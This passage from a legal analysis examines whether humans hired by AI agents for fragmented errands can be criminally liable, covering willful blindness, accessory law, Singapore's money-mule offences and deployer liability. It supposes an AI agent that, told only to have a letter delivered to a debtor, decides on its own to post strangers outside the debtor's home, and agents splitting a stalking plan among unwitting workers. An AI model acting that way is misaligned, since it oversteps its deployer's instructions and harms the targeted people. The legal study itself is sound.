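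The court took its requirement of a clear suspicion from *Manifest Shipping*, an English marine insurance case that it quotes at length. Lord Scott warned there that suspicion can range from vague unease to firm belief, and required it to be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". Lord Hobhouse thought that the most useful question was why the person had not inquired. They are treated as knowing if they did not want to know for certain, but not if they were lazy, grossly negligent or believed that nothing was wrong.

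Motive could determine which of two workers is willfully blind even if they behaved identically. Both might have equally strong suspicions and ask no questions, one because a truthful answer would make them an accomplice, the other because the listing has drawn dozens of applicants and an awkward question might lose them the job. Under the Singapore test, only the first is willfully blind. In the Ninth Circuit both may be, because *Heredia* removed the need to prove motive, and wanting a fee is hardly coercion. Judge Kleinfeld agreed with the result in *Heredia* but thought that removing the motive requirement was a mistake. He pointed out that Heredia could be convicted of knowing there was marijuana in the car on a suspicion too weak to let her testify as a witness that it was there.

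Prosecutors may not need the doctrine of willful blindness. As the Singapore Court of Appeal explained, some people do not look because they already know, and a court can treat the failure to look as evidence of actual knowledge. A worker who accepted a plainly sinister errand without asking any questions might lose on that basis. In Adili's case, the prosecutors ruled out this argument by accepting that he did not know.

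### What exactly the worker must have known

A drug courier may not know one fact, the contents of a suitcase or a car. A worker under task fragmentation knows their whole errand, and it is harder to define what they don't know. They might suspect that something is wrong, that the client plans a certain type of crime, or that this client means to follow a particular person home on Thursday. Courts have to decide how specific the suspicion must be, and English courts have addressed this most directly in cases on accessories.

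This view starts from the rule in *Johnson v Youden* that an accessory must know the essential matters of the offence. A court may infer this knowledge if the person shuts their eyes to the obvious. The accessory need not know that those matters amount to a crime. In that case, three partners in a law firm handled the sale of a house for more than the legal maximum. Two did not know about the extra payment and were not guilty. The third learned of it before the sale was complete and was guilty, although he had persuaded himself that it was lawful.

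*R v Bainbridge* (1959) settled how much detail an accomplice must know about the crime. Bainbridge bought oxygen-cutting equipment for some acquaintances, who used it six weeks later to break into a bank. He said he had suspected something illegal, perhaps breaking up stolen goods, but knew nothing about a bank. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld his conviction, holding that he need not have known the date or place so long as he knew the others intended a crime of that type. But the court said that suspecting some illegal venture would not have been enough.

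In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a member of a paramilitary group drove his car ahead of another to guide it to a pub. He knew the men following him were going to carry out an attack, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or something else. They threw a bomb, and the House of Lords upheld Maxwell's conviction because bombing was one of the crimes he must have had in mind. *R v Jogee (Appellant)*, by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, gives the example of somebody who sells weapons without caring how the buyer uses them.

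If the deployer does stalk the target, a worker who thought stalking was the likely purpose can be an accessory, because the type of crime matches. Under *Maxwell*, so can a worker who expected stalking, burglary or robbery but did not know which. But under *Bainbridge*, it is not enough for a worker to think only that "this can't be entirely legal", with no particular type of crime in mind. Suspecting that a process server was trespassing would not be enough either, because trespass is a different type of offence from stalking.

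Fragmentation makes this last kind of suspicion more likely. The worker who notes which car is parked outside an address at night might imagine a burglary, an affair, an insurance dispute or a quarrel over parking. The more purposes an errand could serve, the less likely any one of them is to seem highly probable. So a planner does not have to convince workers that an errand is innocent, as long as their unease stays vague.

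Legislatures can reduce this difficulty by defining offences broadly. The judges in *Jewell* disagreed about willful blindness, but all agreed that a courier need only know that the car contains a controlled drug, not which one, because the American statute covered controlled substances as a class. Singapore law, by contrast, requires knowledge of the specific drug. A statute against gathering information for use in any crime would cover workers who suspected a crime but could not say which.

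Timing is also a problem. The official comment on section 2.02(7), quoted in *Jewell*, limits the high-probability rule to existing facts and excludes the future results of the defendant's conduct. Simons also notes that courts have not applied willful blindness to results, such as a death. A client's present intention to stalk somebody is an existing fact, so a worker can be willfully blind to it. But the agent that was asked to have a letter delivered to a debtor may have decided to post strangers outside the debtor's home only after the first reports came in. In that case, the plan did not exist when workers wrote those reports, so they could not have been willfully blind to it.

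A draft guide by the Criminal Bar Association (2012) recorded that English courts had sometimes stretched "knowledge" to include belief, contemplation or foresight. In *R v Jogee*, its 2016 ruling on intention, the UK Supreme Court said that an accessory must also know any existing facts necessary to make the conduct criminal. That ruling gives a worker who merely foresaw stalking as one possibility a better argument against liability.

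### Helping with a crime and agreeing to one

In England, it makes little difference whether a worker who knew enough also wanted the crime to happen. 6KBW's *Secondary Parties Crime*, a paper from a set of London barristers, describes a shopkeeper who sells an article knowing that the buyer will use it in a burglary. The shopkeeper is guilty of the burglary even if they hoped the buyer would change their mind. In *National Coal Board v Gamble*, a case from the 1950s, Mr Justice Devlin said much the same about selling a gun to a known killer. Saying that they only wanted the fee would therefore not help the knowing worker.

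American federal law appears to require more. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on crimes involving AI, someone who aids and abets must act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, not merely with knowledge of it. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that a person has the necessary intent if they actively take part in a crime with full knowledge of the circumstances that constitute it. The Court left open the case of a person who only incidentally helps, such as a gun-shop owner who knows what a customer is planning and does not care. A worker who spends five mornings gathering information for a stalker seems more like an active participant than the shop owner does, but a defence lawyer would dispute this.

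*Rosemond* matters even more for its rule about timing. Rosemond took part in a marijuana sale where someone fired a gun at a buyer running off with the drugs. Prosecutors charged him with either firing the gun or helping whoever did. The Court held that a helper is guilty of the gun offence only if they knew about the gun in advance, while they could still walk away.

Suppose the worker outside the building learns the client's purpose on the third morning. If they return on the fourth, they act with advance knowledge. If they instead learn it from a news report a week after the last morning, they are not guilty of helping, because it is too late to withdraw. Workers on short errands are therefore less likely to be guilty, since someone who photographs an address and leaves has only a few minutes to find anything out.

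Accessory liability also requires a crime to assist. According to the NSW Public Defenders' *Principles of Complicity*, a guide to the law in New South Wales, prosecutors must prove that the main offence was committed and that the accessory knew the facts that made it an offence, including the main offender's state of mind. A human deployer who wants to stalk somebody has the required state of mind. But when the agent alone planned the nightly visits to the debtor, no human had it, so even a worker who suspected harassment may have nobody to be an accessory to. Prosecutors would then have to show that the worker's own visit was a crime, which is difficult if it happened only once.

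Conspiracy is narrower in a different way, because the offence is the agreement itself. According to Just Security, the defendant must have knowingly entered that agreement and intended the planned crime to take place. Judges in the Ninth Circuit may give the willful-blindness instruction in conspiracy cases, but willful blindness can establish only that the defendant knew what an agreement was for. It cannot establish that there was an agreement, and the Second Circuit has refused to let prosecutors use the doctrine to prove that a defendant intended to join one.

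The three workers in the stalking example never agreed to anything with one another, and may not know of one another. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court refused to treat several borrowers as members of one conspiracy merely because they had all used the same dishonest loan broker. The AI agent is in the broker's position. The knowing worker might have agreed with the deployer through the agent. If no guilty human is behind the agent, even that agreement is doubtful, because federal courts do not count an agreement with an undercover officer who only pretends to join the conspiracy.

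The table shows the likely results for the worker who watches the building, assuming a human deployer goes on to stalk the target.

| What the worker thought | Crime of knowingly supplying a stalker | Accessory to stalking in England | Conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the purpose | Guilty | Guilty | Only if they agreed to the stalking |
| Thought stalking highly probable and avoided finding out | Guilty, if silence counts as avoidance | Probably guilty | Only if they agreed to the stalking |
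| Thought there was a 20% chance of stalking | Not guilty | Doubtful since *Jogee* | Not guilty |
| Suspected something illegal but nothing specific | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Missed the red flags | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Had no reason to suspect | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

England has other offences that could cover some of these workers. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on charging people who help with crimes, includes the Serious Crime Act 2007 and the offence of participating in the activities of an organised crime group. Under the 2007 Act, it is an offence to assist a crime while believing that somebody will commit it, even if nobody does. The organised-crime offence, in a 2015 Act, also applies to a person who reasonably suspects that they are helping such a group, so it could cover a worker who had suspicions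 but was not willfully blind. But the group's crimes must be serious ones committed for gain, and it must have at least three people who act or agree to act together, so a lone stalker using an AI agent would not qualify.

### Conviction for a smaller wrong

A worker who knows nothing about the larger plan may still understand that their own errand is dishonest. Suppose the agent posts a fourth errand: take out a bank loan for a car and hand the car to the client. The listing tells the worker to say on the application that the car is for their own use. The client then uses the car to follow the target. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1014, makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to an insured bank to influence its decision on a loan. The worker knew the statement was false, so prosecutors don't need to rely on willful blindness. The worker's ignorance of the stalking is no defence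 to this charge, though it remains a defence to a charge of helping the stalker.

In Singapore, a courier's life depended on this distinction. Gobi Avedian brought heroin into the country, believing it was a mild drug mixed with chocolate. The trial judge convicted him only of attempting to import a less serious drug, the crime he thought he was committing. On appeal, the court convicted him of importing heroin and sentenced him to death. In *Gobi a/l Avedian v PP* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal reconsidered the case in the light of *Adili*. It decided, as it later summarised in *Rahmat bin Karimon v PP* (2021), that prosecutors could not use a statutory presumption of knowledge to presume willful blindness. The court restored the lesser conviction, with a sentence of 15 years in prison and ten strokes of the cane.

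Punishing people for what they understood is fairer than pretending that they knew the rest, and the case is often easier to prove. It can also help investigators, because a worker charged with lying to a bank has a reason to hand over the agent's messages. But the penalty reflects the lie and not the stalking, and prosecutors need a lie or some other offence to charge. A worker who photographs the address from the pavement has usually done nothing unlawful, though one who climbs a fence to do so may be guilty of trespass. None of the original three errands requires a false statement or a trespass, and a careful planner would avoid errands that do.

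## The view that careless contributors should be punished too

Willful blindness does not cover the careless worker, who read the instruction to come five mornings in a row and stay out of sight but suspected nothing. A legislature could still make that worker guilty by requiring less than knowledge, and several have done so for money laundering. A money mule receives or moves criminal money for someone else, knowingly or not. The mule's errand, much like those in the stalking example, is small, easy, paid and explained by a cover story.

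### Why Singapore changed its law

According to the Singapore Police Force's public notice *Amendments to Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes*, police investigated more than 19,000 money mules between 2020 and 2022, but prosecutors took only 236 cases to court. In *Second Reading of the CDSA and CMA Bills*, Teo (2023), the minister who introduced the reform, blamed the difficulty of proving what mules knew. She gave the example of a phishing scam involving the bank OCBC, which cost 790 victims S$13.7 million. Police identified more than 120 suspected mules, and prosecutors could charge nine with mule offences. Most mules told the police that they did not know the money was criminal or who was giving them instructions.

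Some of them were lying. Teo described a person who sold the login details for their Singpass account, Singapore's national digital identity, and then went to the police pretending to be a victim. The person confessed only after a long investigation. Scammers had coached some users on what to tell the police.

Teo gave two arguments for the reform. The first was that if prosecutors have less to prove, guilty people can no longer escape by "simply claiming ignorance". The second was that people who lend a stranger their bank account ought to be more careful, even if they honestly suspect nothing. Only the second argument justifies punishing carelessness. The first is aimed at people who lie about what they knew, so convicting an honest but careless mule would be an unintended side effect.

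The opposition politician Sylvia Lim supported the bill but questioned the figures. In her speech *On the Computer Misuse Act*, she asked whether the other 98.7% of cases had all failed because prosecutors could not prove intention, or some for other reasons. The next day, Teo answered Lim's related question about future prosecution rates by saying that the goal was far fewer mules, not more prosecutions. Teo did not answer the question about past cases.

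Lim's question matters because changing the mental element helps only with cases that failed on that element. Some of the 19,000 may have been blameless, and in other cases the police may have lacked evidence of who had used the account. Prosecutors also did not have to prove actual knowledge under the old law, since, as Teo acknowledged, "reasonable grounds to believe" that the money was criminal were enough. Few investigations led to court, but the prosecution figures do not establish that a strict knowledge requirement was the reason.

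### What the new offences require

Singapore's Parliament passed the reform in May 2023, and it took effect on 8 February 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *CDSA and CMA Bill Amendments*. The reform created three offences for people who move criminal money without clearly knowing what it is.

Rash money laundering means going ahead with a transaction despite suspicions, without enquiring further. Teo gave the example of a man who answers an advertisement for an "accounts manager" and earns S$2,000 a month for passing more than S$100,000 a week through his own account. He suspects the money is criminal but carries on without checking. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of S$250,000. If there were an equivalent offence for errands, the worker outside the building who suspects something would be guilty of it. Prosecutors would not have to prove the high probability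 that the U.S. Supreme Court required in *Global-Tech*.

The offence that corresponds to the careless worker is negligent money laundering, which means going ahead despite red flags that an ordinary, reasonable person would notice. In Teo's example, a man rents out his bank account to a stranger for S$800 and says he suspected nothing. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a S$150,000 fine.

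The third offence, in section 55A of Singapore's main law on the proceeds of crime, reaches further. It applies to anyone involved in an arrangement that in fact helps somebody keep or control criminal money, in any of four circumstances:

- The criminal money involved is out of proportion to the person's known income.
- The person lets somebody else use their payment account without taking reasonable steps to find out why.
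- Money passes through the person's account and they have not taken reasonable steps to find out where it came from or where it was going.
- The person exchanges money with somebody without taking reasonable steps to find out who and where that somebody is.

The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a S$50,000 fine. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person suspected anything. The person has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that the arrangement involved criminal money. Teo told Parliament that the presumption of innocence still applies because prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. They must prove the transfer and the failure to check to that standard, but the defendant must prove that they had no reason to know, which is the issue that matters most to an unwitting contributor.

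A companion law made it a crime for people to disclose their own Singpass details when they know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that somebody will use them to commit an offence. A person can commit this crime by disclosing the details for gain, or without taking reasonable steps to find out who the recipient is.

### Prosecutions since 2024

Prosecutions rose sharply. According to The Star's *More than 230 money mules charged under new Singapore sentencing guidelines* (2025), the authorities charged 230 mules between August 2024 and March 2025. That was almost as many as in the three years Teo had complained about. One was a 23-year-old who let strangers use five bank accounts for S$5,200. They laundered about S$487,000 through them, and he went to prison for 19 months and two weeks.

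Later figures combine mules with scammers. Police charged more than 660 people in 2024, according to Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*. In 2025 they investigated more than 7,000 people and charged more than 940, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they investigated more than 2,900 and charged at least 470, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Across 2025 and the first half of 2026, police charged roughly one of every six or seven people they investigated, compared with about one prosecution for every 80 mules before the reform.

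The change in the law probably contributed to this, but the figures don't show how much because they don't separate the new offences from the old ones, which are still in use. In April 2026, Yap Ching Gun was sentenced to seven months in prison and one stroke of the cane. An unknown person had recruited him on Telegram to collect cash from an elderly scam victim. He was convicted under the older offence, according to the Singapore Police Force's *First Money Mule To Be Caned For Involvement In Investment Scam* (2026). His errand was closer to a RentAHuman listing than most mule work is, and prosecutors did not need a lower standard to convict him.

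There are some signs of the deterrence Teo wanted. Police investigated more than 9,600 people for mule offences in 2023, up from more than 7,800 the year before (Shanmugam, 2024, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question*). By 2025 the total was lower, even though it included scammers as well as mules. But reported scams also fell that year, and the police were blocking phone lines and websites on a large scale, so there may have been less money to move.

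The leading case on section 55A, the Singapore High Court's *Galvez Mary Joe Blanco v Public Prosecutor* (2026), involved a domestic worker from the Philippines who was unwitting at first. An older colleague in the same household, Maria, had met a man on TikTok who said he was an American soldier with profits from gold to collect. Maria had no bank account, so she asked Galvez to receive the money and send it to Thailand for a small fee. Galvez received S$118,133 in two weeks and sent on all but about S$2,000. Police traced S$20,300 of the S$118,133 to two victims of love scams, aged 61 and 70.

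Galvez said she had suspected nothing when the first payments arrived, S$3,000 and then S$2,000. When S$45,000 followed, she became alarmed. She accepted that by then she had reasonable grounds to believe the money came from crime, but she sent it on, along with another S$66,000. She pleaded guilty to failing to take reasonable steps to find out where the money was going, and a judge gave her 40 days in prison. The High Court refused to reduce the sentence, and calculated that she would have received more than four months under its new sentencing framework.

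Her lawyers had asked the court to recognise "victim mules", people whom a trusted person has groomed and deceived, and to make a fine the starting point for their sentences. The judges declined because many mules, if not most, are only partly victims. They thought the statute already distinguished degrees of fault, with knowledge or reasonable grounds to believe as the most serious, rashness and negligence in the middle, and a bare failure to check arguably the least serious.

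The court did not decide whether the bottom offence is one of strict liability, because Galvez had given up any defence by pleading guilty. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen to a mule who honestly noticed nothing, but part of the reasoning would count against such a person. The court treated one victim's age as a reason for a heavier sentence, although Galvez knew nothing about her, because it considered a mule who makes no checks to be at least indifferent to who the victims are. That is fair to a mule who carried on after becoming alarmed, but not to one who was never indifferent to the victims because he didn't realise there were any.

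### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany also punishes careless laundering, but sets a higher threshold than Singapore. Under section 261(6) of its Criminal Code, a person who handles criminal property is guilty if they failed to recognise it as such through gross negligence (*Leichtfertigkeit*). The maximum sentence is two years in prison, compared with five for the intentional offence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1997 that the criminal origin must be glaringly obvious and that the person must ignore it out of particular indifference or gross inattention. A worker who only failed to think hard enough would not be guilty.

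The United Kingdom's main laundering offences, in the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, require at least suspicion. A person who joins an arrangement that they know or suspect helps somebody to keep or control criminal property can receive up to 14 years in prison. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), which concerned the same word in an earlier statute, the Court of Appeal held that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough. A worker who saw a 20% chance that the client was a criminal would not be willfully blind under the American test, but would probably meet the British test for suspicion.

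Under the British statute, anyone who reports their suspicion to the authorities before acting, and receives consent, commits no offence by going ahead. People in regulated businesses such as banks have a stricter duty. They can be guilty of failing to report if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if they suspected nothing. Parliament thus imposed the negligence standard on trained professionals but not on ordinary account holders.

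The National Security Act 2023 extends a negligence standard to the general public. Section 3 makes it an offence to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service's activities relating to the UK, if the person knows this or "ought reasonably to know" it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The court must judge what the person ought to have known in light of what else they knew, so it cannot assume they had read the news about Russian recruitment on Telegram. The offence has no financial limit or list of suspicious acts, so photographing a building could be enough. That makes section 3 the closest of these laws to a general offence of running errands carelessly.

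The best-known proxy case since the Act did not test that wording. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, had been in contact with Russia's Wagner Group, and he and Jake Reeves admitted offences under the Act. In 2025 a jury convicted three others of aggravated arson. They knew they were burning down a warehouse, so they could be convicted of that charge without knowing about the Russian client. If they had only been asked to photograph the warehouse, their ignorance of the client would have been an obstacle to conviction.

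The table shows how each standard would apply to the three kinds of worker if a legislature copied that standard into an offence of helping a stalker.

| Model | Fault required | Maximum prison term in the original | Suspecting worker | Careless worker | Unsuspecting worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, rash laundering | Suspicion without enquiry | 5 years | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
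| Singapore, negligent laundering | Missing red flags | 3 years | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Singapore, section 55A | Failure to take reasonable steps | 3 years | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if they made no reasonable checks and cannot prove the defence |
| Germany, section 261(6) | Gross negligence | 2 years | Guilty, perhaps of the intentional offence | Guilty only if the purpose was obvious | Not guilty |
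| UK, Proceeds of Crime Act | Suspicion | 14 years | Guilty unless they reported it and had consent | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| UK, National Security Act | Ought reasonably to know | 14 years | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |

Maximum sentences do not match the degree of fault. A careless person faces up to 14 years under the British security law but only up to two under the German laundering law, even though the German law requires gross carelessness. The difference probably reflects the harm each legislature feared. A single maximum would be difficult to set for errands, because the harm could range from a nuisance to a murder.

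### Outlawing the division itself

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Criminals responded by sending runners, known as smurfs, to several banks with smaller sums. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions, meaning to split or arrange them in order to evade the reports. This is a crime even if the money does not come from a crime and each deposit would be lawful on its own.

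*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned how much a defendant had to know to be guilty. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 in blackjack losses and returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a payment that large, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but said he did not know it was a crime to do so.

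The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The statute then punished only those who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that this required knowing that structuring was illegal. It thought structuring was "not inevitably nefarious", since someone might avoid a report to hide money from a former spouse or to reduce the risk of burglary. The same year, Congress gave structuring its own penalty provision without the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew of the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but no longer that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

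A legislature could try to outlaw task fragmentation in the same way, by making it a crime to divide a project among several people in order to hide its purpose. Police could then act before the stalker reached the target, and prosecutors would not have to wait for a completed crime, as they do with innocent agency. But the structuring law depends on a reporting threshold, and a run of $9,500 deposits is suspicious only because that threshold is $10,000. Errands have no equivalent threshold, and almost every business divides its work among people who do not see the whole, so prosecutors would have to rely entirely on proving that the work was divided to conceal its purpose.

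It is also unclear who the defendant would be. A deployer who told the agent to keep the workers uninformed would be guilty, but that person already intends a crime and is the easiest to convict under existing law. The deployer who asked for a letter to reach a debtor would not be guilty, because the agent decided to divide the job, perhaps only for efficiency. The workers are in the position of smurfs, and the American statute covers people who assist in structuring only if they too mean to evade the reports. A smurf who has never heard of the reports commits no offence, and neither would a worker who does not know that the project has been divided.

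A legislature could create the missing threshold first. For example, it might require hiring platforms to report any client who commissions three or more tasks about the same private person in a month. Spreading the tasks over three platforms to avoid a report would then be much like Ratzlaf going from bank to bank. The rule would improve detection more than it would extend criminal liability, since an AI agent could still spread the tasks without anyone telling it to. It would also affect innocent clients. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring investigations and found that, where the source of the money was known, about nine in ten involved legally earned money. Congress restricted seizures in structuring cases two years later.

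### Krook's proposals for workers

Krook recommends strict liability for workers and deployers where a risk is common knowledge. He also expects courts to develop a duty for workers to take reasonable care to ensure that the AI agents they deal with are not giving illegal orders, making errors or otherwise acting unlawfully. In his example, an agent asks a worker to accept a huge transfer of money, and the worker would be negligent to agree without making checks. He thinks the duty would become more demanding as the public learned more about the harm agents can do, particularly after a major incident.

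A worker who asked sensible questions and received convincing answers would be innocent under a duty of care but guilty under strict liability. Strict liability would mostly add convictions of people who were careful but unlucky. Limiting it to commonly known risks narrows the difference, because a person who ignores a risk that everyone knows about has usually been negligent anyway.

Krook argues that strict liability encourages vigilance and deters future offenders, but he is discussing AI developers, whom he compares to chemical manufacturers. He does not develop the case for imposing it on workers. A manufacturer can test its products, buy insurance and spread the cost over thousands of sales, but someone who takes one errand for $20 can do none of this and can avoid the risk only by refusing the job.

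The duty of care is more promising, but it would need legislation. Breaching a duty of care normally leads to compensation, not punishment. English courts treat negligence as criminal only in extreme cases, and the House of Lords held in *R v Jones* (2006) that judges can no longer create new offences. A duty that applied only to dealings with AI agents would also be hard to follow, since workers often cannot tell whether a client is a program. It would make more sense to base the duty on the errand, whoever posted it.

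Singapore has in effect done this, one item at a time. It first covered bank accounts and Singpass, then created offences for people who hand over SIM cards. Teo (2024), in *Second Reading of the Law Enforcement and Other Matters Bill*, defended the SIM card offences by pointing to the limits of existing law. A later bill, for which Goh (2026) gave the closing speech in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, adds offences for misusing online accounts. Each law rests on the easily remembered rule that you should not let a stranger use what is yours. A similar list for errands might include secretly watching a private person, carrying a sealed package for an unidentified client and lending one's name to a company. If the list also included taking a photograph or buying a backpack, it would make criminals of a large part of the public.

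### The gullible

People who miss red flags are often less able than others to spot them. Lim told Parliament about a constituent whose bank account the police had frozen. The woman could not explain coherently what had happened and seemed to Lim to be cognitively impaired. Teo answered that the police would consider a person's mental capacity, that prosecutors would ask whether a case was in the public interest, and that the new offences were not meant for people whom scammers had genuinely tricked.

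Later court cases suggest that these assurances have limits. In 2026 a court rejected arguments about the mental condition of a woman who had acted as a money mule (CNA, *'Highly gullible' woman acted as money mule; court rejects mental condition arguments*, 2026). A psychiatric report had found that she had below-average intelligence, struggled with abstract ideas such as money laundering, and believed the scammers were her friends. A month later a judge jailed 70-year-old Christina Cheong Yoke Lin for ten weeks for receiving money without finding out its source. She had believed the man who asked her to do it was her boyfriend (AsiaOne, *Woman, 70, jailed for acting as money mule for online 'boyfriend'*, 2026).

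Cheong's case is less clear than it first appears. *Repeat offender jailed for assisting love scammer* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that she had committed an earlier offence linked to a love scam, for which a court ordered psychiatric treatment in 2019, and that more than S$38,000 passed through her account the second time. The earlier case gave her a warning that most mules never get. But a person who falls for the same trick twice may be unusually bad at recognising it, in which case prison is unlikely to help her recognise it in future.

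The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in the 1960s that punishing negligence can be fair, but only if the person failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and was capable of taking them. A worker who was distracted, or in a hurry to earn the fee, meets both conditions. Someone who could not have understood the warning signs meets only the first. Singapore relies mainly on police, prosecutors and sentencing judges to make allowances for such people. Writing Hart's second condition into the offence would be safer, because an incapable person could then be acquitted without depending on a prosecutor's sympathy.

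Sentencing can soften the effect of a low fault requirement, but only after a conviction. In September 2026 the Singapore High Court rejected as "too blunt" a guideline that made detention the usual sentence even for young offenders in scam cases (Lum, 2026, *Jail or reformative training not default sentence for young money mules*). The judges moved four people who had offended between the ages of 16 and 19 from reformative training, a form of detention, to probation. They distinguished a first offender who had misjudged the situation from one with several similar offences. Some young people detained under the guideline would presumably have received probation if the ruling had come earlier.

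### The cost to ordinary work

A duty to check is a small burden on bank customers, because hardly anyone needs to lend a stranger their account. It would be a greater burden on people who run errands. Mystery shoppers, couriers and people who photograph houses for insurers often have no idea why the client wants the job done, and the client may have good reasons for not telling them. If every worker had to find out, many would refuse harmless work, and others would ask and lose the job to somebody who didn't.

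Supporters of a lower standard could reply that a reasonable person asks questions only when something looks wrong. A worker would not need to ask why someone wanted a single photograph of a shop front, but would need to ask about five mornings of hidden watching. A German-style threshold of gross negligence would protect workers further, as would a British-style defence for those who reported their suspicions first. These limits answer most of the objection, but they also make the offence much less useful against a competent planner. A worker is not negligent for believing an agent's story that would satisfy a reasonable person, so the law would mostly catch workers on badly disguised errands.

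Punishing careless contributors might still do some good. If workers had to ask questions, the agent would sometimes lie in writing, and investigators could later use the lie against the deployer. Planners would also have to avoid the most obviously suspicious errands, which some plans require. Whether these benefits justify convicting careless people depends heavily on how often a plan leaves visible warning signs.

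A lower standard of fault for workers does least to close Krook's gap where that gap is widest. The laundering laws all require money or property that came from a crime. If an agent posted strangers outside a debtor's home without being told to, there may be no crime for a careless worker to have helped with. A legislature could avoid this problem by punishing anyone who negligently contributes to serious harm, even if nobody else is guilty. But the night-time visitor who should have realised that a stranger at the door would frighten the debtor could then be convicted, while the person who set the agent to work went free.

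## The view that liability belongs with deployers, developers and platforms

On this view, criminal law should focus on the parties who could have seen or stopped the whole plan, and laws against careless workers may target the wrong people. The worker outside the debtor's home could have refused only one job, which the agent would then have offered to another applicant. The deployer chose the goal and supplied the money. The developer decided what the agent could do without asking, and the platform held every listing and payment that passed through it.

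In practice, blame often falls on the person nearest the harm. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the case as a sign that liability may fall on the closest human, however little control that person had. A worker hired by an AI agent is just as close to the harm as that driver, whose job was to watch the road, but has far less chance of preventing it.

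### Recklessness by the deployer

A deployer who asked for something lawful may still have been reckless about how the agent would do it. Suppose the creditor gives the agent $5,000 and tells it to make the debtor pay. If the agent has always behaved well, the creditor may have no particular risk in mind. A prosecutor has a much better case of recklessness if the agent sent strangers to another debtor's workplace last month, and the creditor read the complaint and restarted the agent with the same instructions.

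*People v. Knoller* (2007), which Just Security discusses, shows how strong the evidence that a defendant was aware of a danger can be. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. In about 30 earlier incidents, the dogs had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control. People had told Knoller to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The California Supreme Court held that a murder conviction required that she was aware her conduct endangered life, but not that she intended to kill. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) gives the military example of a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before.

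General awareness that AI agents sometimes misbehave is much weaker evidence than a specific warning. Krook suggests that AI companies' chief executives have already admitted the danger by predicting that AI may end the world, but those predictions are general, whereas Knoller was warned about her own two dogs. Even specific warnings may not persuade a jury. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known about the defect and put costs first, but the jury acquitted the company.

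The offence must also be one that a person can commit recklessly, and the conduct must be the deployer's own. A low fault requirement is not enough, as English harassment law shows. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers a person who ought to have known that their conduct amounted to harassment, but only if that person pursued a course of conduct. The creditor typed one instruction. A court could treat the nightly visits as the creditor's conduct if the agent were like a timer set to ring the debtor's phone every night, but the creditor did not choose the visits.

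Krook proposes avoiding the question of fault by treating an agent like an escaped animal. The model is the Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers strictly liable for harm done by dangerous species. That Act provides compensation, not punishment, so the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a closer criminal model. Under it, an owner can be guilty if a dog is dangerously out of control, even if they did not expect it. Krook concedes that foreseeability would probably still matter in practice, because a deployer might have no reason to think that an agent with a clean record was dangerous.

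### Adding up what a company knew

When the deployer is a company, different employees may each know part of the plan. American courts addressed this problem in a case about the $10,000 cash-reporting rule that Ratzlaf was trying to evade. James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 from the Bank of New England on 31 occasions, each time by cashing two to four cheques for smaller amounts at once, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* The bank did not file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that if several employees each knew part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of those parts.

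The First Circuit approved that instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). It reasoned that companies divide their operations into small components, so a company's knowledge must be the sum of what the people handling those components know. The bank had in effect divided its work so that no single employee needed to understand the whole, and the court did not accept this as an excuse.

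Adding facts together does not always produce the fact that matters. As NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* points out, somebody still has to add $5,500 to $5,500 and notice that the total exceeds $10,000. In the stalking example, the agent has done the equivalent by combining a departure time, an address and a parked car into a description of the target's day. A court might have to attribute such an inference to a bank by legal fiction, whereas here the inference was actually made, though only by software.

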